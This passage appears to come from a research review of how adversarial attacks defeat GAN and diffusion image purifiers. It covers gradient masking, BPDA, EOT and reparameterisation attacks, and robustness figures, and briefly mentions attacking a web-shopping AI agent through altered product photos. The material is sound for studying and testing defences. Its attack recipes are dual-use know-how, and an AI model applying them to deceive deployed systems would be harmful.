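The term ℓⱼ is the usual loss, computed after autoencoder j has cleaned the image, so it falls as the classifier favours the target class more strongly over the others. Dⱼ is the score from detector j, which rejects an image when the score exceeds the threshold τⱼ. Carlini and Wagner set stricter thresholds than the original MagNet, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, so that any image their copies accepted would probably get past the originals too.

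The adversarial images succeeded against the defender's 16 autoencoders, which the attack had never used, 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average L2 change rose from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. Keeping the weights secret achieved little because adversarial examples transfer between models that do the same job, and the attacker can train as many such models as they like.

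Carlini and Wagner recommend testing any claim of grey-box security with attacks made on a copy of the whole defence. Samangouei and colleagues ran milder black-box tests, because their substitute network had no generator in front of it.

### Why Defense-GAN's gradients are hard to follow

Defense-GAN has no single pass to send gradients through, only a search in which each of the L steps moves z a little:

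$$z_{t+1} = z_t - \eta\,\nabla_z \|G(z_t) - x\|_2^2$$

Here η is the size of the step. Since x enters the calculation at every step, its effect on z accumulates:

$$\frac{dz_{t+1}}{dx} = A_t\,\frac{dz_t}{dx} + B_t$$

B_t is the direct effect of x on this step, and A_t describes how a small shift in z before the step changes z after it. "Unrolling" the search means computing these terms for all L steps. The contribution x makes at the first step is multiplied by every later A. Over 200 steps, it would shrink to less than a billionth of its size if each A multiplied it by 0.9, and grow more than a hundred-million-fold if each multiplied it by 1.1.

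Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020), in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, expect the gradient to vanish over a long search, as it does in recurrent neural networks, which process sequences one element at a time. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, count vanishing and exploding gradients as one form of "obfuscated gradients", their term for gradient masking caused by the defence's design. Gradients can also be "shattered", when an operation in the defence has no useful derivative, or "stochastic", when the defence makes random choices and the gradient differs from run to run. Defense-GAN is also partly random, because its search starts from random points.

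Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, give another reason. Many different images share the same closest point in the generator range, so a small change to x often leaves the cleaned image unchanged, and the gradient is close to zero. But changes along the range survive the search for that point, so even a perfect search would leave the attacker some useful directions, though far fewer than there are pixels.

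Several results suggest that Defense-GAN's high white-box scores come from masked gradients rather than real robustness. For example, Samangouei and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack with no upper limit on the size of the change. An attacker with no limit can turn a 3 into a perfect 7, so a working attack should always succeed. Yet accuracy on MNIST stayed between 91.6% and 98.9%. Athalye and colleagues concluded from failures of this kind that unrolling the search breaks the gradients.

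They also treat it as a warning sign when a one-step attack does more damage than an iterative one. Figures that Alirezaei and Tasdizen collected from earlier work show this in Defense-GAN. Its accuracy was 98.1% on MNIST and 81.4% on Fashion-MNIST under one-step FGSM, compared with 98.9% and 85.2% under iterative PGD. Another warning sign is a black-box attack that does more damage than a white-box one, as happened in the original Defense-GAN tests.

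### How attackers get round a masked gradient

Athalye and colleagues describe three techniques, one for each kind of obfuscated gradient. Attackers have used all three on GAN purifiers.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) replaces a gradient that the attacker can't use with one from a similar function. A purifier P is supposed to return roughly the image it receives, so P(x) ≈ x. The function that returns its input exactly has a derivative of 1, and the attacker pretends that P has the same derivative:

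$$\nabla_x\, C(P(x))\Big|_{x=\hat{x}} \;\approx\; \nabla_x\, C(x)\Big|_{x=P(\hat{x})}$$

The attacker runs the real search to get the cleaned image, works out how each of its pixels affects the classifier, and makes the corresponding changes to the uncleaned image. They then repeat the process on the result. Each step is slightly off, so the attack needs more steps than usual, but the errors tend to average out.

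The attacker uses the approximation only in the backward pass, to compute gradients, and still runs the true purifier in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used an approximation in both passes, their attacks became many times weaker or stopped working.

Reparameterisation avoids the purifier's search. The attacker writes the altered image x′ as G(z) and looks for a suitable z, so every candidate is an image that the generator can produce. A perfect purifier would return such an image unchanged, so the attacker can leave the purifier out of the calculation and send gradients through the generator once.

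Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with randomness. If the defence applies a random transformation t before classifying, the attacker aims for an image that works on average over the possible choices of t. This is practical because the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[C(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x\, C(t(x))\big]$$

The attacker draws several random transformations at each step, computes the gradient for each, and follows the average gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that ten draws per step were enough against one randomised defence.

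### Adversarial examples inside the generator range

The case for Defense-GAN depends on the generator range containing only images that the classifier gets right. Athalye and colleagues tested this on MNIST using reparameterisation. They trained a Wasserstein GAN and a classifier with 99.3% accuracy, and for each test image x they looked for the z that minimised

$$\|G(z) - x\|_2^2 + c \cdot \ell(G(z))$$

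The first term keeps the generated image close to the original, and the second rewards a wrong label. Each search started from the z whose image was closest to x and ran 50,000 steps of gradient descent in less than a minute.

The attack found an adversarial example among the images the generator can produce every time. Fooling the undefended classifier took an average L2 change of 1.45, and restricting the attack to the generator's images raised this to about 2.1. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would pass all of these images to the classifier unchanged, so its accuracy against this attack would be zero, although it would still have forced the attacker to make changes 46% larger.

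An image in the generator's range can fool the classifier because the classifier misreads a clear digit, or because the generator has drawn something that is not a clear digit. When Chen and colleagues ran their own attack on Defense-GAN, many of the cleaned images were ambiguous shapes that belonged to no class. They attribute this to "holes" in the latent space, the space of all possible z. GAN training draws z from a bell-shaped distribution, and the holes are values of z that still produce images that don't look like the data. They added a penalty to push the search towards values of z resembling ordinary random draws, but the generator could still produce such images.

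Ilyas, Jalal and colleagues (2017), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, reached a similar result with faces. They had independently designed a purifier almost identical to Defense-GAN. To find its weak points, they searched for pairs of nearly identical generated faces that a classifier labelled as different genders. Of the pairs within their distance limit, 57% received different labels. The search often changed features relevant to gender, such as facial hair, and many of the faces were ambiguous to people too. For those, it is debatable whether either label is a mistake. The classifier's near-total confidence was still a problem, because a slight change in the face reversed its answers.

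### Why an imprecise search looked safer

When Athalye and colleagues gave their generated images to the real Defense-GAN, the attack failed because Defense-GAN's search is only approximate. Given an image G(z), the search tends to settle on a nearby z and return a slightly different image, which the classifier often labels correctly. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA to attack the real search, which left 55% accuracy with L2 changes of at most 4.0. A perfect search would have left 0% accuracy, so on these figures the flawed search looks much better.

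Ilyas and colleagues had noticed the same effect. None of their pairs of faces received different labels after passing through the complete defence. They attributed this to noise from the search and warned against relying on it for security.

Their explanation makes sense, because an attack that looks for the smallest successful change leaves the image just over the class boundary, where noise can easily push it back. But the attacker can prepare for this by moving the image further past the boundary, to where nearby images are also misclassified.

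In a 2019 revision of their paper, Ilyas and colleagues designed an attack that does this. It combines reparameterisation with EOT:

$$\max_z \; \mathbb{E}_\tau\left[\mathcal{L}\Big(C\Big(G(z) + \sigma\frac{\tau}{\|\tau\|_2}\Big),\, y\Big)\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|G(z) - x\|_2 \le 4.0$$

The loss 𝓛 is the score of the strongest wrong class minus the score of the correct class y. The attack adds random noise τ, scaled to a fixed length σ, to imitate the error that Defense-GAN's search will introduce. At every step it averages the loss over 100 samples of this noise, so a candidate gets a high average loss only if the images around it are misclassified too.

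With σ = 0.5, this attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3% on the 10,000 MNIST test images. Defense-GAN was running the 20,000-step search that Athalye and colleagues had attacked. The original settings of 200 steps and 10 restarts give a rougher search, and its reconstructions of the same image can vary a lot from run to run. To attack that version, Ilyas and colleagues tried six larger values of σ, from 1 to 3.5, on each image, which reduced accuracy to 5%.

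The next table sets these results side by side. Distances are L2, on pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Attack on Defense-GAN (MNIST) | Search under attack | Size of change | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner through the unrolled search | 200 steps, 10 restarts | No limit | 91.6–98.9% |
| Reparameterisation | Perfect (hypothetical) | 2.1 on average | 0% |
| BPDA | 20,000 steps, 20 restarts | At most 4.0 | 55% |
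| Reparameterisation with EOT | 20,000 steps, 20 restarts | At most 4.0 | 3% |
| Reparameterisation with EOT | 200 steps, 10 restarts | At most 4.0 | 5% |

The search and the budget were the same in the BPDA row and the row below it, so the 55% was only a loose upper bound on robust accuracy. The real search's imprecision may still help the defender somewhat, since the attack on a perfect search needed an average change of only 2.1, while attacks on the real search were allowed up to 4.0. But it provides far less protection than the 55% suggested.

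### What the designers had claimed

Athalye and colleagues later attacked Defense-GAN with less knowledge than its designers, Samangouei and colleagues, had allowed an attacker. The designers let their white-box attacker see even the random starting points of the search. The later attacker knew how the defence chooses its random numbers but not which ones it had drawn.

An L2 change of 4.0 is large for an MNIST digit, since an average change of 1.45 was enough to fool the undefended classifier. Ilyas and colleagues used smaller budgets of 1.5 and 2.5 to test their own adversarially trained classifiers, so those results cannot fairly be compared with Defense-GAN's 3%. The original tests, however, allowed even larger changes. FGSM at ε = 0.3 can move a digit by as much as 8.4 in L2, and Carlini and Wagner's attack had no limit.

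The norms also differ. The later attacks' L2 budget allows a single pixel to change by more than 0.3, so those attacks did not directly test accuracy under an L∞ budget of 0.3. They did test the broader claim that Defense-GAN works against any attack, and the specific claim about Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack.

APE-GAN is a less clear case, because Shen and colleagues claimed white-box security only against attacks on the classifier alone. On a strict reading, Carlini and Wagner's attack fell outside that claim. *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) points out that many papers likewise claim white-box security only against an attacker who is unaware of the defence. It cites the denoiser HGD, whose designers acknowledged that their "white-box" attacks were oblivious in this sense. But Shen and colleagues published APE-GAN's code and trained models,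 so an attacker can download the purifier and include it in an attack.

### Later tests of Defense-GAN

Chen and colleagues returned to the problem of unrolling and found a more efficient way to compute the gradient. Their attack runs the search to the end, takes five steps backwards from the result, then repeats those five steps forwards, computing gradients only through this short stretch. They prove that, under some conditions, this gives roughly the first few terms of an infinite series for the true gradient. These terms matter most when the later ones shrink.

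On two-class MNIST problems, such as telling a 3 from a 5, the attack needed an average change of 2.8, converted to pixel values from 0 to 1, compared with 3.6 for BPDA. Cutting z, the generator's list of random input numbers, from 32 numbers to 8 raised the change that BPDA needed to 5.8, while this attack needed 2.9. BPDA relies on the cleaned image closely resembling the attacked one, and a generator with only 8 numbers to adjust can't match most images closely. Testing such a defence with BPDA alone would therefore have suggested that a weaker generator made it safer.

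Chen and colleagues rate Defense-GAN's protection as comparable to that of adversarial training, but Alirezaei and Tasdizen's results suggest it is weaker. When they ran BPDA on Defense-GAN with Fashion-MNIST images, accuracy dropped to 26.6%, whereas an adversarially trained classifier kept 71.7% under PGD at ε = 0.3. The true gap may be wider, since BPDA is not the strongest attack on Defense-GAN.

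Researchers have also tried to repair the design. Huang, Tu and Xu sped up the search by using an encoder to choose its starting point, but Alirezaei and Tasdizen consider that this version still relies on gradient masking. Alirezaei and Tasdizen propose dropping the classifier. They train a generator that takes a class as well as random numbers z, search for the image closest to x that it can generate in each class, and choose the class with the best match. The score for each match combines its distance from x with a small penalty for unlikely values of z, so the decision depends directly on that distance. At the closest match, a tiny shift in z barely changes the distance, so an attacker can get a usable gradient without unrolling the search.

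These results look more plausible than Defense-GAN's because stronger attacks lower accuracy more. On MNIST, accuracy was about 96% under black-box FGSM, 86.4% under white-box FGSM and 85.8% under white-box PGD. But the protection is modest, as PGD cut accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 84.5% to 36.9%, and adversarial training did better on both datasets. These figures are upper bounds, since a more carefully designed attack might lower them further. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past thirteen later defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, even though the defences' designers had already tried their own adaptive attacks.

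## Would a better generative model fix the defence?

A better generator might have kept Defense-GAN from generating shapes that belong to no class, but the classifier could still have misclassified some of the clear images. Purifiers built on diffusion models, a newer and stronger kind of image generator, keep much more accuracy than Defense-GAN, but their reported accuracy has also fallen as the attacks on them improved.

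### What has to hold for a purifier to work

Suppose a purifier P replaces each image with the closest image in the generator range. It will stop every attack within an L2 budget ε if three things are true:

- Every real image lies within a small distance η of the generator range.
- The search always finds the nearest generated image.
- The classifier labels the cleaned version of each real image correctly, and gives the same label to every generated image near it.

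The word "near" in the last condition needs a number, and the triangle inequality supplies one: the direct distance between two points is never longer than a detour. Take a real image x, whose cleaned version P(x) is at most η away. The attacker changes x into x′, at most ε away. The generated image P(x) is then within η + ε of x′, so the generated image nearest to x′ can't be further off than that. Going from P(x) to P(x′) by way of x and x′ therefore covers at most

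$$\|P(x)-P(x')\| \;\le\; \underbrace{\|P(x)-x\|}_{\le\, \eta} + \underbrace{\|x-x'\|}_{\le\, \varepsilon} + \underbrace{\|x'-P(x')\|}_{\le\, \eta+\varepsilon} \;\le\; 2\varepsilon + 2\eta$$

With ε = 1.5 and η = 0.5, the three legs are 0.5, 1.5 and 2.0, which add up to 4.0. A change of 1.5 to the input can become a change of 4.0 after perfect cleaning.

This worst case can occur. For example, if x is at 0 on a line and the generator can produce only two images, one at −0.5 and one just below 3.5, the purifier maps x to −0.5. If the attacker moves x to 1.5, the second image becomes slightly closer than the first, so the purifier's output moves by almost 4.0.

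With a purifier, the classifier only has to handle images that the generator can produce, but it has to give them the same label as x out to a distance of 4.0, rather than 1.5 without a purifier. An ordinary classifier doesn't manage this. In tests by Athalye and colleagues, an average change of 2.1 was enough to find a misclassified digit that the generator could produce. Projection alone therefore doesn't remove the need for a robust classifier.

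A better generator helps by reducing η, but it doesn't change ε. Even if η were zero, the bound would be 2ε, or 3.0 in the example, which is twice the attacker's budget. The doubling arises because the generator's range isn't flat. If it were, projection would never move two images further apart, so the cleaned versions would stay within 1.5 of each other. Digit images don't form a flat surface, because the average of a 3 and a 7 is a smudge rather than another digit.

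Ilyas and colleagues also consider a purifier that rejects any input lying more than η from the image its search returns. The last leg of the detour is then at most η, and the bound falls to 2η + ε, or 2.5 in the example. This check also makes the second condition unnecessary, because the bound holds even if the search doesn't return the nearest image. However, the check would also reject some clean images. With only one starting point, Defense-GAN's search often ended at the wrong digit for clean images, and the check would reject many of those inputs.

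To meet the third condition, Ilyas and colleagues train the classifier for it. They search for two generated images that lie within 2ε + 2η of each other but receive very different answers, then adjust the classifier's weights θ to bring the answers together:

$$\min_\theta \; \mu \max_{\|G(z)-G(z')\|\,\le\, 2\varepsilon+2\eta} \mathcal{L}\big(C_\theta(G(z)),\, C_\theta(G(z'))\big) \;+\; (1-\mu)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\, C_\theta(x_i)\big)$$

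The second term is the ordinary loss on the N training images, and μ sets the balance between the two terms. Generator quality matters here too, because a poor generator forces the designer to choose a large η. The classifier then has to give similar answers for images whose correct answers may differ.

On the celebrity faces, this training cut the share of close pairs with different labels from 57% to 22%. On MNIST, Ilyas and colleagues alternated it with adversarial training, using an autoencoder's decoder as the generator instead of a GAN. Under a PGD attack with an L2 budget of 1.5, the classifier kept 96.3% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for adversarial training alone. The gain came from making the classifier more robust, not from cleaning its inputs. It may be overstated, because raising the budget to 2.5 lowered accuracy only to 95.2%, an oddly small drop, and they report no attack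 other than PGD on this classifier.

### A connected range contains images between the classes

There is a deeper obstacle to the third condition, which training cannot remove. A GAN usually draws z from a single bell-shaped distribution, and its generator is continuous, so a small change in z makes a small change in the image. If z moves gradually from a value that produces a 3 to one that produces an 8, the image also changes gradually, and the classifier's label has to switch somewhere along the way. On either side of that switch are two almost identical generated images with different labels.

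So no classifier that recognises both digits can be stable over the whole range. At best, training can make the change from 3 to 8 happen among images that are neither digit, far from the cleaned version of any real digit, and make the classifier unsure there. The training by Ilyas and colleagues seems to have made a face classifier less sure near the point where its answer changes. The average divergence between the probabilities it gave for the two images in a close pair fell from 2.47 to 0.08.

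Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, turned this observation into a theorem. They model real data as one thin sheet per class, with some noise around each sheet and no two sheets touching. For a density threshold λ, they consider the region where images have density at least λ. They prove that if the classes are far enough apart compared with the noise, there is a threshold λ* for which this region covers every sheet, but no connected piece of it covers two.

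Jang and colleagues consider the case where z comes from a mixture of n bell curves and the data has more than n sheets. They prove that, at the threshold λ*, the region for any continuous generator has a different number of pieces from the region for the real data. So the generator produces some images whose density is at least λ* under the generator but below λ* in the real data. A purifier can return one of these as its "clean" image. MNIST has ten digits and a standard GAN draws z from one bell curve, so the mismatch applies.

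The result holds however the generator is trained. A larger network or a longer training run might make the bridges between classes thinner, but can't remove them. But the theorem gives no minimum size for the bridges, so we can't use it to predict how often a purifier will land on one.

Jang and colleagues tested generators on two-dimensional data, where they could plot the results. The data formed two interlocking half-moons, three spiral arms, or two concentric circles. Instead of GANs, they used reversible networks, in which every point corresponds to exactly one z. A "class-ignorant" generator drew z from one fewer bell curve than there were classes and was trained without labels. A "class-aware" generator had one bell curve for each class and learned each class separately. The class-ignorant generators produced bridges between the classes, while the class-aware ones mostly kept the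 classes apart.

They then moved points 0.2 off their curve at right angles and used each generator as a purifier to bring them back. The table gives the average distance between each cleaned point and its original.

| Data | Class-ignorant generator | Class-aware generator |
|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.647 | 0.148 |
| Spirals | 1.523 | 0.443 |
| Circles | 0.699 | 0.180 |

Leaving the points where they were would have given 0.2, so the class-ignorant purifiers did at least three times worse than no purifier. The class-aware purifiers did slightly better than no purifier on half-moons and circles, but worse on the spirals.

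Jang and colleagues found that some searches failed because they began on the wrong half-moon and got stuck there, and others because they moved onto a bridge and stopped on or beyond it. The class-aware purifier begins one search in each class, so some of its advantage in the table comes from better starting points. In a further test, Jang and colleagues gave both kinds of purifier the same number of starts and used them to correct a classifier they had deliberately trained badly. Judging by the plots, the class-aware purifier still did better.

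Separate classes would make the third condition achievable. If each class has its own piece of the generator's range, and the pieces lie more than 2ε + 2η apart, cleaning can't move an image from one class to another, and the classifier only has to be right on each piece. But a generator can't push apart classes that really are similar. Alirezaei and Tasdizen's generator has a separate set of images for each class, yet it did badly against PGD on Fashion-MNIST, where some shirts look a lot like coats.

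### Diffusion models as purifiers

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from images. Given pure noise, it can produce a new picture by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses the same ability to clean an image. As Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fragile by Design*, describe it, DiffPure first mixes the possibly attacked image x′ with random noise n:

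$$x_T = \sqrt{\alpha_T}\; x' + \sqrt{1-\alpha_T}\; n$$

The model then removes the noise step by step. α_T sets how much of the image survives. If α_T were 0.9, the image would keep about 95% of its contrast, and the noise added to each pixel would typically be about 0.32 in size. The usual L∞ budget on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.03 on pixel values from 0 to 1, so the noise would be much larger than the perturbation.

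Nie and colleagues proved that attacked and clean images become harder to tell apart as the noise increases. In the limit, the noise erases both the attack and the picture, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that a noisy 3 will be restored as a 3. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, call restoring an image to the wrong class "purification error", and point out that it forces designers to keep the noise low. The boundaries between classes also remain. For any fixed draw of the noise, the cleaned image changes continuously with the input, so its label has to switch somewhere.

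Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with an adaptive attack, which most purifiers had not been given. As with Defense-GAN, the long chain of steps made this difficult. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, and for a long chain this needs more memory than a graphics card has. They instead used the adjoint method, which saves memory but gives only approximate gradients. DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this attack.

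Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, questioned whether the adjoint method was the best way to attack such a purifier, and proposed computing gradients through a shorter denoising chain with fewer, larger steps. *DiffAttack* (2023) reported that a stronger attack cut DiffPure's accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88%, well below the roughly 65% that the best defences without diffusion models kept in the same setting. *ADBM* (2024) argues that even these tests were too weak, because they either lacked the full gradient or used too few attack steps and random samples. Its own tests used only five denoising steps and left DiffPure with between 42% and 49% accuracy, depending on how much noise DiffPure added.

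Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, computed the exact gradient. Their method saves only the image and the random noise at each step. It then works backwards one step at a time, recomputing each step and finding the gradient through it. This takes longer, but the memory needed for the gradient does not grow with the length of the chain.

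| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 (L∞, 8/255) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Designers' own test, adjoint method (2022) | 70.64% |
| *DiffAttack* (2023) | 46.88% |
| *ADBM* (2024) | 42.16–49.02% |
| Du and colleagues, exact gradient (2026) | 42.75% |

Better attacks probably explain most of the fall, but some of it comes from differences in how the tests were run. Du and colleagues also attacked a version that uses a discrete diffusion model, which has a fixed list of noise levels, and reduced its accuracy to 35.29%.

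Evaluations can also overstate an attack's success. DiffPure cleans the same image slightly differently each time, so counting a single failed cleaning as a success for the attacker exaggerates the attack's strength. Du and colleagues reran the attack from *DiffAttack*, judging each image by the average of 50 cleanings, and measured 61.57% accuracy rather than the published 46.88%. Their own attack reduced accuracy to 42.75% under the same test. The figure published in 2023 seems to be close to this partly by luck, because lenient scoring made up for a weaker attack.

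Even the lowest of these figures is much better than the 3% that Defense-GAN kept on MNIST, an easier dataset, although the norms and budgets differ. The kind of generative model also matters. A purifier that uses an energy-based model, which scores how plausible an image is and nudges the image towards a better score, kept only 6.08% when Du and colleagues attacked it. A stronger generator adds some robustness, but less than the first reports suggested.

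### More noise, and closer copies

Nguyen and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off between noise and content with NADD, a purifier that adds far more noise than DiffPure, then steers the denoising back towards the input to preserve the content. The target is a ring around the input, close enough to keep the class but not so close that the perturbation returns. The steering stops before the last stages of denoising. When Nguyen and colleagues continued it to the end, robust accuracy fell almost to zero because the model rebuilt the perturbation along with the image.

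Defense-GAN had the same trouble when its search ran for too long. The first and third conditions are in tension here, because a generator that can reproduce every real image closely (a small η) can often do the same for an attacked image. Extending the range of images the generator can reproduce therefore doesn't necessarily make the defence safer.

The results for NADD and DiffPure also depend heavily on the choice of attack. All figures below are for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and the same classifier design. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that needs no tuning.

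| Attack | DiffPure | NADD |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | 81.45% | 85.24% |
| AutoAttack | 63.06% | 71.09% |
| PGD with EOT | 46.84% | 59.52% |

Only the last row is close to the true robust accuracy, and it is still an upper bound. BPDA is a weak attack here because its approximation fails when a diffusion purifier changes too much of the image. A designer who tested DiffPure with BPDA alone would have overstated its robust accuracy by at least 35 percentage points.

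Under the strongest of these attacks, NADD keeps 59.52%, almost 13 points more than DiffPure but less than the 66.01% kept by the best adversarially trained classifier in the comparison. NADD's result has had less scrutiny than DiffPure's, since Nguyen and colleagues leave attacks tailored to its noise and steering for future work. DiffPure lost most of its apparent robustness when follow-up studies tested it with tailored attacks.

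### Weaknesses that purifiers share

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* that keeping the purifier secret, or switching between several, may not help. They built attack images using one small diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, then tested the same images, unchanged, on eight other purifiers. The attack was plain PGD with EOT, at an L∞ budget of 4/255 on ImageNet-style photographs, and took 2.3 minutes per image. The table gives the percentage of images that each system misclassified.

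| Purifier | Attack on the classifier alone | Attack through the small purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4 | 94.2 |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 32.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG compression | 19.4 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense | 6.0 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 6.2 | 91.2 |

The last five are all diffusion purifiers, and four of them look excellent on the oblivious test in the first column. The second column shows results for an attack that assumes a purifier is present but doesn't use knowledge of which one. This attack succeeded on an average of 79.5% of images across the eight purifiers. A few of these errors came from purification itself, which caused errors on between 2% and 13% of unattacked images.

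Attacks transfer much better from strong purifiers to weak ones than the other way round. Attacks made through the mean filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues explain that a weak filter leaves many parts of the image open to manipulation, and a stronger purifier later cleans most of them. An attack that has survived a strong purifier has to rely on the few parts that other purifiers also leave open.

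The experiment favours the attacker in one respect, because every system used the same classifier, an ordinary ResNet-50 without adversarial training, and the attacker had its weights. An attacker who had to guess the classifier too would presumably do worse. Wang and colleagues list Defense-GAN and APE-GAN among existing purifiers but didn't test them, so we don't know whether these attacks would work against GANs. It would be surprising if APE-GAN resisted them when DiffPure didn't.

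DCDefense, short for Divide-and-Conquer, did better in a test from November 2026. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) used it to protect an AI agent that reads web-shop pages and picks a product. The attacker could alter one product photo by up to 64/255, a visible change, and designed the attack to survive the compression and resizing that websites apply. The agent still chose correctly on 85.0% of the attacked pages with the purifier, compared with at most 40.0% with simple measures, such as JPEG compression, that did no more harm to clean pages than the purifier did. That is a real advantage, but the attacker didn't know about the purifier.

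Oblivious perturbations are easy to remove in other settings too. Chen, Zhang and colleagues studied tools that add perturbations to people's photos to stop an image generator from learning their faces. Here the photo's owner adds the perturbation, and the person who wants to copy the face tries to remove it. A few passes of ordinary smoothing filters undid the protection from all four tools they tested. In both settings, the person removing the perturbation has the advantage of choosing a method after the perturbation is fixed.

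The agent tests also include an example of the first condition failing. Many purifiers shrink their input to 256 × 256 pixels, the size their diffusion model was trained on, and cannot reproduce small print at that size. When Lin, Guo and colleagues purified photographs containing text this way, the model answering questions about them lost 35.7 percentage points of accuracy, even with no attack. Running the purifier on overlapping tiles of the full-size image cut the loss to 4.0 points.

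### Realistic reconstructions are harder to attack

The best evidence that a better generator gives real protection comes from image compression. A learned compression model compresses an image and then reconstructs it, losing some detail, which may include the attacker's perturbation. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how close a reconstruction is to the original from how realistic it is, meaning how much it looks like a natural photograph, even if some details are invented. For example, a realistic model that has lost the exact texture of a tree's leaves will fill in a plausible texture.

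One of the models they tested, CRDR, has a realism setting, so they could vary realism without changing the network. They attacked it with PGD on ImageNet at 4/255, with full access to its gradients, and kept increasing the number of steps.

| PGD steps | Accuracy, low realism | Accuracy, high realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
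| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 200 | 7.70% | 19.94% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

High realism helps in every row. Part of the benefit is that the classifier is more accurate on realistic pictures, whether or not they have been attacked. But realism also helps against the attack itself, since after 400 steps the high-realism version kept 31% of its clean accuracy, compared with 17% for the low-realism version. The figures level off after about 200 steps, so running the same attack for longer probably wouldn't change them much.

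Räber and colleagues took care to check for gradient masking. They trained a separate network to imitate each compression model and used its gradients in place of the real ones. One older model, Hyperprior, had kept 78.84% accuracy under PGD with its own gradients. The imitation's gradients cut this to 0.98%, a clear case of masking. For high-realism CRDR, the imitation left 47.62% and the true gradients 35.88%, so the true gradients were evidently working. (At 16/255 the imitation sometimes did better, so there may be some masking at large budgets.)

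HiFiC is a compression model that uses GAN training to make its reconstructions realistic. The most effective attack left it with 11.83% accuracy, compared with 0.98% for Hyperprior, which the researchers treat as its low-realism counterpart. The protection is modest, but unlike APE-GAN's, it survived attacks designed to defeat it.

However, when Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of eleven leading robust classifiers, the accuracy of all eleven fell. This fits the distance argument that cleaning can enlarge a change as well as remove it. A classifier trained to withstand changes of a certain size may gain nothing from a purifier that sometimes enlarges them.

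### What the cost of attacks leaves open

Diffusion models produce the most realistic reconstructions, so on this evidence they should make the best purifiers, but they are hard to test. Räber and colleagues left out diffusion-based compression because attacking it properly would have taken too much computation. An attack has to run the purifier at every step, and Lee and Kim's diffusion purifier takes over an hour to clean 100 images on a graphics card where CRDR takes 1.5 seconds. In a small trial at 8/255, Räber and colleagues still reduced accuracy with that purifier to about 20%.

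Strong attacks take so much compute that papers often run weaker ones, which raises the published accuracies. Nguyen and colleagues gave PGD 200 steps on CIFAR-10 but only 20 on ImageNet, and tested 512 images. High-realism CRDR lost 16 points between 10 steps and 200, so a diffusion purifier's accuracy on ImageNet after 20 steps could be well above its robust accuracy. NADD's record of 44.23% on ImageNet, at 4/255, is also uncertain because sources disagree about which attack produced the số it is compared with. Nguyen and colleagues describe it as a result under AutoAttack and compare it with 42.15% for Lee and Kim's purifier, but Räber and colleagues list the 42.15% as a PGD result. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was more than 11 points higher under AutoAttack than under PGD.

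Attacks on diffusion purifiers can now compute exact gradients without running out of memory, but they are still slow. Until someone runs long attacks on large images, it will be unclear how much of the accuracy the purifiers keep on those images comes from restoring realistic images and how much from the computation needed to attack them.

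## Does training a classifier with a GAN protect it from other attacks?

When a defence uses a GAN only to train the classifier, an attacker with full access can attack the whole defence by running PGD on the finished classifier, without running a slow purifier at every step. However, training can also mask gradients, so high accuracy under attack may mean only that the attack was weak.

The most promising of these designs trains a classifier on realistic changes to whole images, and it gave some protection against four kinds of attack not used in training. Researchers tested most of the other designs only on attacks similar to the training attack, and in those tests ordinary adversarial training on PGD examples often did as well or better.

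### A generator that makes the attacks

The Generative Adversarial Trainer is an early design of this type. Lee, Han and Lee (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Trainer*, give the generator a gradient instead of random numbers. For an image x with label y, the gradient Δ measures how each pixel affects F_y, the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. The generator turns Δ into a perturbation G(Δ), and trains to minimise

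$$F_y\big(x + G(\Delta)\big) + c\,\|G(\Delta)\|_2^2$$

The first term falls when the perturbation lowers the classifier's confidence in the right answer, and the second keeps the perturbation small. The classifier then takes a training step on original and perturbed images, weighted equally, and training continues to alternate between the two networks.

The constant c is hard to set. Lee and colleagues warn that if it is too low, the generator finds only a trivial solution with a huge perturbation, and if it is too high, the generator produces no perturbation. With no perturbation, the classifier just trains on each clean image twice. A generator could also produce only a few patterns that work for many images, and the classifier would only have to learn to ignore those. PGD is less prone to this because it computes a new perturbation for every image. Such a generator would also lose the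 variety that *Robustness-via-Synthesis* presents as its advantage over PGD.

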